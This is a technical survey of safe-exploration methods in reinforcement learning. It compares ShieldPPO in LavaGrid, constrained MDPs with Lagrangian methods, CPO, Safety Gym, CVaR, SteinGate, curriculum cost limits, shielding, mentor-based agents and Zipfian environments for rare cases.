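The last LavaGrid experiment used the version with three possible goals. ShieldPPO found the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average, and after 50,000 in the worst run. The agents trained with the other algorithms all ended up standing still. The rewards again discouraged walking, since a ten-tile route would cross lava in about 5% of episodes and earn about −40 on average.

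### How far the results support the case

LavaGrid is designed so that memory helps, and ShieldPPO was the only algorithm compared that kept a table of past mistakes. Its masking formula guarantees that it never repeats a mistake, so that result is not an experimental finding. It was not known in advance whether the ban would hinder exploration and reduce the return. In this environment, it helped exploration and increased the return.

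The other algorithms' performance depends heavily on the penalty for stepping onto lava. If the penalty were 100 instead of 1000, an agent that always took the best path and ignored the codes would earn at least 3.4 on average in the one-goal version. PPO would then have much less incentive to stand still, and ShieldPPO's return advantage would probably shrink. Shperberg and colleagues reported results only for the penalty of 1000.

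The 200-episode result is mainly evidence about common hazards. About 12 of those episodes would contain lava, and it would be red in 11 of them. Purple lava, the rarest kind, would have only about a 12% chance of appearing at all, so the mistakes that the other algorithms repeated very likely involved red lava. Shperberg and colleagues plotted the total rate of mistakes but not the number of repeats, which would have measured more directly what they set out to prevent.

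These results date from 2022, and five runs are few when the same algorithm can find the optimal policy in one run and stand still in another. No later paper appears to have rerun the experiments or used LavaGrid, and the sequel moved to the highway simulation. We therefore do not know how newer algorithms would perform in LavaGrid, or whether a different penalty would change the ranking.

### Finding the action that caused the accident

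The table is only useful if it contains the right action. LavaGrid's safety labels identify it immediately, but elsewhere the mistake may come long before the crash, as in Shperberg and colleagues' chain of states:

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

Each state has two actions that both lead to the next state, and sₙ is the crash, so the action to block is the one that led into s₁.

Suppose that the program labels the last action before each crash as the mistake and blocks it. After two crashes, it has blocked both actions in the state before sₙ, so the default policy takes over there and the agent crashes every time it enters the chain. A better program could label the latest action that is not yet in the table. It would work backward through the chain, but with two actions to block in each state, it would need 2n − 1 crashes to reach the real mistake, or 19 for a chain of ten states. With the correct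 label from the start, it would need only one.

Chance makes the problem harder. If an action causes a crash only once in 100 attempts, the agent may take it safely many times before the accident, so an investigator may reasonably blame something else.

Shperberg and colleagues suggest two remedies, running a simulator backward and human investigation, but both have limits. A simulator helps only if it reproduces the hazard, and it is most likely to lack the rare ones. Researchers could add a hazard to the simulator after an accident, which would be soon enough to prevent a repeat of the mistake but not the first occurrence.

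People already investigate aircraft accidents and self-driving car crashes. Investigating every accident is realistic when they are infrequent, but an agent that learns from scratch may have thousands. In the highway simulation, training stopped after each collision while an expert, one of the authors, studied the agent's path and a video of the episode. The work was manageable because each rule the expert wrote covered a whole class of mistakes. If each rule had blocked only one exact state and action, as in ShieldPPO's table, the same number of investigations would have prevented far fewer collisions.

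Another way to avoid assigning blame is to learn a model of the environment and calculate the danger from it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates as the agent gathers data. The agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids to improve the estimates, so there is a trade-off between safety and exploration. ShieldPPO's permanent bans avoid that trade-off for recorded mistakes, but they leave the agent no way to discover that a ban was wrong.

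## The case for limiting average or worst-case cost

Any useful agent runs some risk. A car, for example, can rule out accidents only by staying in the garage. Many researchers therefore think that a benchmark should set a limit on harm and compare the returns of the agents that stay within it.

Suppose the limit is one accident per 100 episodes. One agent has an average return of 8 and two accidents per 100 episodes, while another has a return of 6 and 0.8 accidents. The second agent ranks higher because the first is over the limit. This is true even if all of the second agent's accidents were the same mistake, which would disqualify it under a ban on repeated mistakes.

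### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function and a limit d. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to find the policy π that does the following:

maximize J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d

R and C are the reward and cost at each step, and E is the average over episodes. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit. If stepping onto lava has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and we ignore discounting, then J_C is the probability that an episode ends in lava. A limit of 0.01 allows an average of one such episode in 100.

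A simpler alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a wide circle and incurred costs when it left a safe region narrower than the circle. When they subtracted the cost itself from the reward, the robot pursued rewards and incurred enormous costs, and when they subtracted five times the cost, it avoided costs and never learned to earn rewards. With a constraint, the designer chooses how much harm to tolerate and the algorithm works out the penalty.

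### Adjusting the price of harm

A Lagrangian method treats the penalty as a price, λ, that changes during training. The program first runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. It then updates the price:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with a multiplier, λ, that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. After each batch, the program subtracts the cost limit from the average cost, multiplies the difference by the learning rate α, and adds the result to λ. It then trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. Suppose that the limit is 25, α is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. An average cost of 45 raises λ to 1, and a cost of 35 in the next batch raises it to 1.5. If the cost then falls to 15, λ drops back to 1.

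In Lagrangian methods, the penalty weight on cost rises only after the harm has happened. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the four-legged robot roughly respected its cost limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Its cost then rose faster than the penalty weight. Starting with a weight of 1000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. These methods don't guarantee that the policy meets the limit until training has converged.

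Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to stay near the limit throughout training. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect the return and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return that meets two conditions:

current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ d

average KL divergence from the current policy ≤ δ

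The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. It must stay small because the estimates become unreliable for very different policies. If the current policy costs 24 and the limit is 25, CPO allows only updates with a predicted cost increase of at most 1. If the current policy is over the limit and no nearby policy would meet it, CPO updates the policy only to reduce the cost, regardless of the reward.

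The estimates can still be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost after an update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the policy may exceed the limit by up to 1,400ε, which is 14 even when ε is only 0.01. The bound therefore gives weak protection where a single accident is unacceptable. But in practice, CPO's average cost settled close to the limit in every task that Achiam and colleagues tried.

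### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot environments that it described as a way to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while training. In a typical task, a robot has to reach a target, push a box or press a button without entering dangerous areas or touching dangerous objects.

Earlier researchers, such as Achiam and colleagues in 2017, had plotted costs during training, but they used different environments and procedures. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed Safety Gym's 18 benchmark environments as a common test. They proposed measuring the final policy's return, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training, which they called the cost rate. Later work continued to show return and cost curves together, and *GUARD*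 (2023) built a larger benchmark on Safety Gym.

Ray and colleagues gave several reasons for measuring safety separately from reward. A designer cannot calculate the right penalty for unsafe behavior before training, and a penalty that produces a safe final policy may still allow a lot of harm during training. A separate cost is also easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

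Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that designers can make mistakes in the cost function just as they can in the reward. Ray and colleagues replied that an algorithm could learn the cost function from human judgments, as other algorithms already do for rewards. This makes the cost function easier to specify, but human judges may also overlook a hazard they have never seen.

The cost rate does not distinguish repeated mistakes from new ones. If every mistake has the same cost, an agent that makes 100 different mistakes once each has the same cost rate as one that makes a single mistake 100 times in the same period. LavaGrid was designed to tell these two agents apart.

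Safety Gym's hazards are also much more common than LavaGrid's. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a successor to Safety Gym with a cost limit of 25 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can take 25 of them in every episode and stay within the limit. The layout changes randomly each episode, so the robot has to learn what hazards have in common, which is nearly impossible in LavaGrid.

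The best algorithm depends on the test. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) also found that CPO often exceeded its limit in Safety Gym, while PPO-Lagrangian met it. In LavaGrid, however, CPO learned a better policy than PPO-Lagrangian.

### What an average misses

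Suppose that a hazard costing 1 strikes in 0.1% of episodes and the limit is 0.01. An agent that never avoids the hazard has an expected cost of

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

The average cost is a tenth of the limit, so the agent complies, and training won't correct its behavior. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty weight on cost falls to zero because the average cost is below the limit. In CPO, the policy is well within the cost constraint, so the update depends only on the reward. Chemingui and colleagues call this problem "expectation myopia."

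An agent could meet the same limit without avoiding the rarer hazards in LavaGrid. In the one-goal version, an agent that avoided all the red lava but walked into every blue or purple tile would have an accident in at most about 0.36% of episodes, well within a limit of 1%.

A designer can lower the limit, but a very low limit may make learning much harder. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many episodes their algorithm needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the numbers grow in proportion to:

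- SAH³ ÷ ε², if the cost may exceed the limit by up to ε
- SAH⁵ ÷ (ε²ζ²), if the cost may not exceed the limit at all

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the second formula is H² ÷ ζ² times the first, where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. With 100 steps per episode and a margin of 10, a strict limit requires about 100 times as many episodes. If the limit is 0.01, the margin can't be larger than 0.01, so the ratio is at least 100 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular problem may be far easier. Even the strict version only keeps the average cost within the limit, so accidents can still happen.

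### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs. If the fraction is 5% and there are 1,000 episodes, CVaR is the average of the 50 highest costs. In the example above, one of those costs is 1 and the other 49 are 0, so CVaR is 0.02.

| Fraction of episodes | Average cost | Within a limit of 0.01? |
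|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | Yes |
| Worst 25% | 0.004 | Yes |
| Worst 5% | 0.02 | No |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | No |

The fraction has to match the rarity of the hazard. If the hazard struck in only 0.01% of episodes, the average over the worst 5% would be 0.002, and the agent would again meet the limit.

When an episode costs either 0 or 1, limiting CVaR is the same as setting a stricter limit on the average cost. Limiting the average cost to 0.01 over the worst 5% of episodes allows a hazard to strike in at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, of all episodes. The designer could get the same result by limiting the average cost over all episodes to 0.0005. This applies to LavaGrid if lava is the only source of cost.

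CVaR adds more when accidents differ in severity. Suppose in 1,000 episodes, one policy has ten accidents with a cost of 1 each, while another has a single accident with a cost of 10. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per episode, but over the worst 0.1% of episodes, the first policy's average is 1 and the second's is 10.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) is designed to control this tail during learning. Actor-critic algorithms train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the results. A cost critic usually predicts only the average cost, but WCSAC estimates the distribution of costs, from which the program can calculate the average over the worst fraction.

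The estimate depends on the shape the program assumes for the distribution. A normal curve, for instance, fits rare disasters badly. With the same mean and spread as the example above, it underestimates the average cost over the worst 0.1% of episodes, giving about 0.11 instead of 1, and overestimates the average over the worst 5%, giving 0.066 instead of 0.02.

In LavaGrid, even the more cautious of the two WCSAC settings averaged cost over the worst 25% of episodes. Purple lava, the rarest kind, appears in about 0.06% of episodes in the one-goal version, so it would add at most 0.0024 to that average. WCSAC's tendency not to move is therefore poor evidence that it had learned about purple lava.

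### Comparing costs with a safe reference

The tail is hard to estimate during training because disasters are rare and the policy keeps changing. Chemingui and colleagues developed SteinGate to compare all of the agent's recent costs with a distribution that the designer considers safe.

The program first divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. If the limit is 25, a cost of 10 becomes 0.4, while costs of 26 and 2,500 both become 1. The safe reference has one share of episodes at exactly 0, another at 1, and a smooth curve for those in between. With the default settings, most of the curve lies below half the limit.

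After each batch, the program calculates a safety score, in which a higher number means more danger:

U = risk under the reference + weight × mismatch with the reference

The mismatch grows if too few episodes have zero cost, too many exceed the limit, or the costs in between don't follow the reference curve. The program checks this last condition with the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which needs only a sample of the agent's costs and a formula for the reference curve, so the program doesn't have to fit a curve to the agent's rare disasters.

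If U is at most 0.10, the next update aims to increase the return, with CPO as the underlying optimizer. Otherwise, the update ignores the return and reduces the cost. A large reward therefore can't offset more harm, as it can when the multiplier in a Lagrangian method is too low.

Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO and with EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme events to the highest costs. They trained each algorithm six times for ten million steps. The table shows the percentage of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the cost limit, followed by the average return of the episodes that did.

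| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%; 19.21 | 98.8%; 3.68 | 98.7%; 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%; 22.86 | 99.7%; 3.23 | 99.8%; 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%; 47.16 | 99.0%; 44.27 | 99.2%; 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%; 18.24 | 99.5%; 15.64 | 99.7%; 16.77 |

SteinGate stayed within the limit about as often as EVO and earned more reward in all four tasks, with the largest gains in the two where the robot travels to a series of targets. CPO earned even more reward, but it broke the limit in about three-quarters of the episodes in those two tasks.

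These results concern costs that often run too high, and they don't show that SteinGate can detect a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. Each check used 16 episodes in the target tasks and 40 in the circle tasks. Such a hazard has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 episodes and 3.9% in 40. SteinGate also stayed safe with batches of eight episodes in CarGoal1, but a smaller batch is even less likely to contain the hazard.

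A shortcut in the program makes the batch size more important. If a batch contains almost no episodes over the limit and its measured risk is below the reference's, the program uses the measured risk in place of U. Under the published default settings, this seems to be the only way to pass the check. If we read the settings correctly, the risk under the reference is about 0.11, which is already above the threshold of 0.10 before the program adds any mismatch. An agent that walks into every rare hazard would then pass whenever its latest batch contained no rare hazards and its other costs were low.

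### Loosening the limit during training

A strict limit can prevent an agent from finding a good policy that meets it. Shperberg and colleagues showed this in RiverGrid, a small gridworld built on Minigrid. The agent has to reach a goal, and the cost is the number of steps it spends in a cold river. They compared the task to training rescue workers, who might survive only three minutes in freezing water but can practice for 15 minutes in warmer water.

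On one map, the agent has to cross at least five river tiles and the limit is five. Walking straight ahead solves the task within the limit. When the limit was five from the beginning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to find this route and learned to stay at the start.

Shperberg and colleagues then began with a looser limit and tightened it gradually. In the simplest schedule, the limit falls in a straight line:

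limit = p × final limit + (1 − p) × starting limit

Here p is the fraction of training completed. If the limit starts at 15 and ends at 5, it is 10 halfway through. With this schedule and with two curved ones, both algorithms found the crossing.

A loose limit early in training can also teach the agent the wrong habit. On a second map, the agent is allowed to step on only one river tile, but it can reach the goal by walking around the water. Both algorithms found this detour when the limit was strict from the start, but with all three fixed schedules they ended with policies that broke the final limit. An agent that has learned to wade straight across may not discover the detour through small changes to its policy.

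An adaptive schedule solved the second map. It tightens the limit only after the agent's return and cost have stabilized. If the agent settles on a policy that breaks the current limit, the program adds random noise to the agent's actions to make it explore. In Safety Gym, this schedule raised PPO-Lagrangian's return by 40% to 900% and CPO's by 15% to 80%, depending on the task. PPO-Lagrangian still met the final limit, but CPO often broke it with or without the schedule.

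The extra freedom allows more harm during training. Over 1,000 episodes, a constant limit of 5 per episode allows a total cost of 5,000, while a limit that falls steadily from 15 to 5 allows 10,000. CPO's estimation errors can add to both totals. Shperberg and colleagues intended their method for agents that can train safely, in an accurate simulator or a protected part of the real world. If training causes real harm, the method is justified only if the final policy improves enough to outweigh that harm.

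RiverGrid doesn't test rare hazards, because the river is there in every episode. If a hazard appears once in 10,000 episodes, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never encountering it, however loose the cost limit is. The agent could then encounter the hazard for the first time after deployment, when the designer no longer accepts the mistakes that were allowed in training.

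A looser cost limit might not get agents moving in LavaGrid, since agents trained with ordinary PPO, which has no cost limit, usually stood still there too.

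## The case for preventing the first mistake

A cost limit allows some accidents, and a ban on repeated mistakes allows one of each kind. Neither is good enough if a single accident is irreparable, as a fatal car crash is. On this view, a test should count the first mistake and measure the chance that an agent operates for its whole lifetime without a catastrophe.

That chance can be low even when the average looks good. An agent with a 0.1% risk of an accident in each episode easily meets a limit of 1%, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes safely. LavaGrid doesn't show this, because the agent goes back to the start after it burns. If the first burn ended the run, an agent that always took the best path and ignored the codes might last only about 17 episodes on average.

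The case for preventing the first mistake is weaker for a fleet of cars, which can lose one and learn from the crash, than for an agent that has only one life or could do irreparable harm to others.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't reliably avoid a first mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell." One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent needs prior knowledge or outside help to do better than guessing.

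### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens to some agents without that assumption.

An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if its expected future reward gets ever closer to the best it could achieve from its current position. This must happen with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Past errors don't count against the agent. An agent stuck in a trap meets the standard, because no policy can do better from there.

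The theorem also needs an assumption about the environment the agent is really in, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven." It rules out any course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to take some course of action, such as walking right for five steps, but takes it only ten times in its life.
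2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the eleventh try, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is also computable, so the agent has to approach optimal performance there too.
3. If the agent never makes the eleventh try, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second, it passes up the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It must therefore make the eleventh try and, by the same argument, the twelfth and every later one.
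4. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches zero. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops encountering opportunities for it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated," arguing that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, and it also seems too strong for an agent that has made its surroundings safe. If an agent could permanently fill in every lava tile on its map, it would count as incapacitated with respect to burning, though it could still move anywhere.

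Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. But both theorems concern an unlimited future and don't establish when the disaster would happen. They also apply only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, which excludes an agent that knows lava is always deadly and so doesn't have to keep checking.

ShieldPPO isn't asymptotically optimal in this sense, because it never repeats a recorded mistake. In some computable environment, a second step into the lava leads to endless reward, and ShieldPPO would miss it. Few designers would mind this, which suggests that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal when mistakes are irreparable.

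An agent that weighs probabilities can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though it may never switch. With the probabilities they chose and a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop, although it may miss a higher reward. The quality of this decision depends on the probabilities the agent started with, which are a form of prior knowledge.

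### Computing a shield from a known model

Designers can also supply prior knowledge as a shield that is complete before the agent acts, unlike ShieldPPO's table. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. Their method treats the problem as a game against the environment, and the shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterward whatever the environment does.

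In one example of shielding, a water tank holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. Sometimes no water flows out, so opening the valve could add 6 liters before the agent can close it. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 liters, so the agent never has to cause an overflow to learn the rule.

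*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same method to a drone on a grid. The drone must avoid buildings while a southwest wind sometimes pushes it off course. In one cell next to a building, the wind can cause a collision whether the drone flies north or east, so the program marks the cell as dangerous. It then works backward, marking any cell where, whichever action the drone takes, the wind could carry it into a marked cell. When no more cells can be added, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the drone out of the marked cells.

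The guarantee holds only if the model covers what happens. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded agent can break the safety rule only after the environment has done something the model rules out. Their game counts this as a win for the agent, so the program computes no response to it. If the drone's model includes only a southwest wind, the shield may allow a move that ends in a crash when a gust comes from the north.

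Guarding against every imaginable gust could leave the drone with no safe action. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if the agent could still keep its chance of disaster over the next h steps within a small, set limit. The risk can add up because the shield recalculates it at every step without counting the risks the agent has already survived. For example, if the limit is 10% over four steps and a shortcut carries a 10% risk, the shield may allow the shortcut each time. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 34% chance of disaster.

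### Asking a supervisor

An agent without a reliable model can ask someone who knows more. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

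One experiment tested Mentee, an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, on a 10×10 gridworld. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, the mentor chose about 6.7% of Mentee's actions. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

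Traps are so common in this experiment that it provides little evidence about rare hazards. Mentee is also not guaranteed to be safe, because it may make a wrong inference from its observations and enter a trap when acting on its own.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the chance of catastrophe directly. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. If μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T steps is

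μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these probabilities, since in reality people see only whether a disaster happened. Its regret is the mentor's chance of finishing without a disaster minus its own. Plaut and colleagues wanted both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

They assumed that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′:

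|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Using advice from a nearby situation therefore adds only a little risk, and the constant L sets how quickly the risk grows with distance.

Their algorithm proposes an action, then asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation. It also asks at random from time to time, to improve its proposals. Plaut and colleagues proved that the algorithm achieves both aims if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. They also proved that without this restriction, in the worst case, an agent must keep asking at a substantial rate or face near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

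The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the positive result to agents that must also earn rewards and are never reset. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven falls further behind at every later step, but its mistake would not count against it under asymptotic optimality.

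The number of questions in this guarantee grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table ignores constant factors, so it shows only how the guarantee scales:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

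These are upper limits, so an agent may need far fewer questions. But even with ten dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, the guarantee has little practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

The mentor has to be reliable too, because low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for the task.

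### Analogy, pretraining and practice

An agent can ask less often if it can apply what it knows to new states. Suppose it crosses a patch of ice in the middle of a map and slides one tile too far. If its designer tells it that all ice behaves alike, it can work out that stepping onto the ice beside a cliff would be fatal, and so avoid a first mistake there without having been near the cliff. But if the ice by the cliff is more slippery than the rest, the agent may fall from a tile it had judged safe.

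Pretraining can supply similar knowledge. The agent learns a safety policy from recorded data or simulated tasks, then follows it while learning a new task. Plaut and colleagues, who study irreversible mistakes, expect that an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks its mentor, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole range of situations. Pretraining helps only to the extent that the data resembles what the agent will meet later.

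A third option is to let the agent make its mistakes in a separate exploration phase. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards. Suppose one action causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 tries on average, and that a catastrophe does no harm during practice but is unacceptable afterward. If the agent tries the action 500 times in practice, there is still a 61% chance that it never sees the catastrophe. It may then choose the action with confidence after practice ends.

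Cohen and colleagues compare safe practice to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown dangers to avoid. The child can learn from a small injury because it resembles a serious one. Plaut and colleagues similarly suggest that someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food later, but their model doesn't include this kind of learning.

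### When nothing resembles the next hazard

Most of these methods fail on idiosyncratic hazards. In LavaGrid, the agent cannot use analogy or pretraining to work out where the lava is under a new code. A practice phase covers only the configurations that come up during it. A designer who knew what every code meant could compute a shield that prevented every mistake, but the agent would then have nothing to learn about the lava. If the designer forgot purple lava, the agent could still burn in up to one episode in about 1,700.

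The remaining option is outside help, which also has a limit. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that without local generalization, an agent faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. Their proof uses a case where one exceptional situation is hidden among many others.

For example, an agent might face 100,000 kinds of situation, each of which comes up about ten times in a million steps. In all but one, action 0 is safe and action 1 is fatal. In the exception, the reverse is true. An agent that asks 10,000 questions can check at most a tenth of the situations, so it has at least a 90% chance of missing the exception. If it always takes action 0 in situations it hasn't checked, it will almost certainly die when the exception comes up. If it tries action 1 in an unchecked situation, that will almost certainly be fatal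 too.

First mistakes are easier to avoid in LavaGrid because the agent can recognize a new situation by its unfamiliar code. If a supervisor who can see the lava gave the agent a safe route whenever a new code appeared, the agent could avoid every first mistake in configurations that have their own code. The rarest configurations share a code, so the agent would have to ask every time it saw that one, because the lava may have moved. In the one-goal version, about 60 of the first 1,000 episodes contain lava, so the agent would need to ask about 61 times at most, including once for the empty map.

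On a real road, the agent may not notice that anything is new. If it mistakes a dog for a plastic bag, it has no reason to ask its supervisor for help. The supervisor also has to recognize the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take certain dangerous actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger when an agent is about to take them. They therefore have the mentor choose the exploratory actions, although they think letting the mentor veto the agent's choices would be better if the mentor could reliably spot the risk.

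### Stating what the agent knows and charging for help

Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever entering an undesirable state. A benchmark for first mistakes should therefore specify exactly what knowledge it allows. In LavaGrid, an agent that knows what the codes mean can avoid all the lava, while an agent that doesn't must learn by entering lava or asking. Comparing how many first mistakes the two agents make would mostly measure the difference in what their designers told them.

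The benchmark's rules should specify any model, training data or analogies the agent receives, and any practice it gets before mistakes count. If the agent can ask for help, the rules should also specify what the supervisor can see and whether an answer applies to one action or a whole route.

Asking for help must also carry a penalty, or the best strategy is to ask all the time. Suppose an agent in LavaGrid loses 10 points for each route it requests, the same number it earns for reaching the goal. If we ignore the small rewards for each step, an agent that asks in all 1,000 episodes earns nothing overall. An agent that asks only about new codes, at most about 61 times, keeps at least 9,390 of its 10,000 points.

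The penalty for each question still depends on a judgment about how much a supervisor's time is worth. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues report questions and regret separately because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A benchmark could likewise list the number of questions beside the number of first mistakes.

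## The case for testing rare cases never met before

In LavaGrid, an agent can do little about a hazard it has never met except ask for help. Real hazards are usually less isolated from what an agent already knows, so some researchers want tests to measure how well it copes with a rare or new situation. They care less about whether it remembers an old mistake, since the same situation may never come back.

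### Rare objects on rare maps

Most environments that vary at random make every variation equally likely. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three that don't. They ranked the cases in each environment from most to least common and gave the case with rank x the probability

p(x) = (1 ÷ Z) × (1 ÷ x^α)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets the skew. When α is 0, all cases are equally likely. When α is 2, the second case is a quarter as likely as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as likely.

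Zipf's Gridworld is the simplest of the three environments. It has 20 fixed maps, each with nine rooms and 20 objects. The agent sees the 7×7 grid of squares around it, with a picture of the target object in one corner. It earns a reward for moving onto the target, but the episode ends without a reward if it touches any other object.

During training, the program draws both the map and the target from a power law with α = 2. The most common target on the most common map comes up in about 39% of episodes, and the rarest target on the rarest map in about one in 400,000. Chan and colleagues then ran two other tests, one with all maps and targets equally likely and one with only the four rarest targets on each of the four rarest maps. These 16 cases make up about one training episode in 18,000, so an agent that failed all of them would lose only about 0.005 percentage points from its training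 score.

The main algorithm was IMPALA, which trains one network on the experience of many copies of the agent. It succeeded in 85% of episodes under the training distribution, 69% when all cases were equally likely and 24% in the rare cases.

Chan and colleagues tried several changes to the learning method:

| Method | Training | All cases equally likely | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
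| IMPALA with image reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| IMPALA with BYOL | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| R2D2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Image reconstruction and BYOL are forms of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from its observations without needing rewards. With image reconstruction, the agent's network also learns to reproduce what the agent sees, which helped a little in the rare cases. BYOL, which trains a network to predict its own internal descriptions of images, made results much worse, possibly because Chan and colleagues had not tuned it for these tasks.

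Changing the agent's memory didn't improve the rare score either. IMPALA normally used an LSTM, which carries information from one step of an episode to the next. Replacing it with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, raised the score over all cases to 0.82 but left the rare score at 0.22. Neither version could look back at earlier episodes, where an agent would find its few experiences of a rare target.

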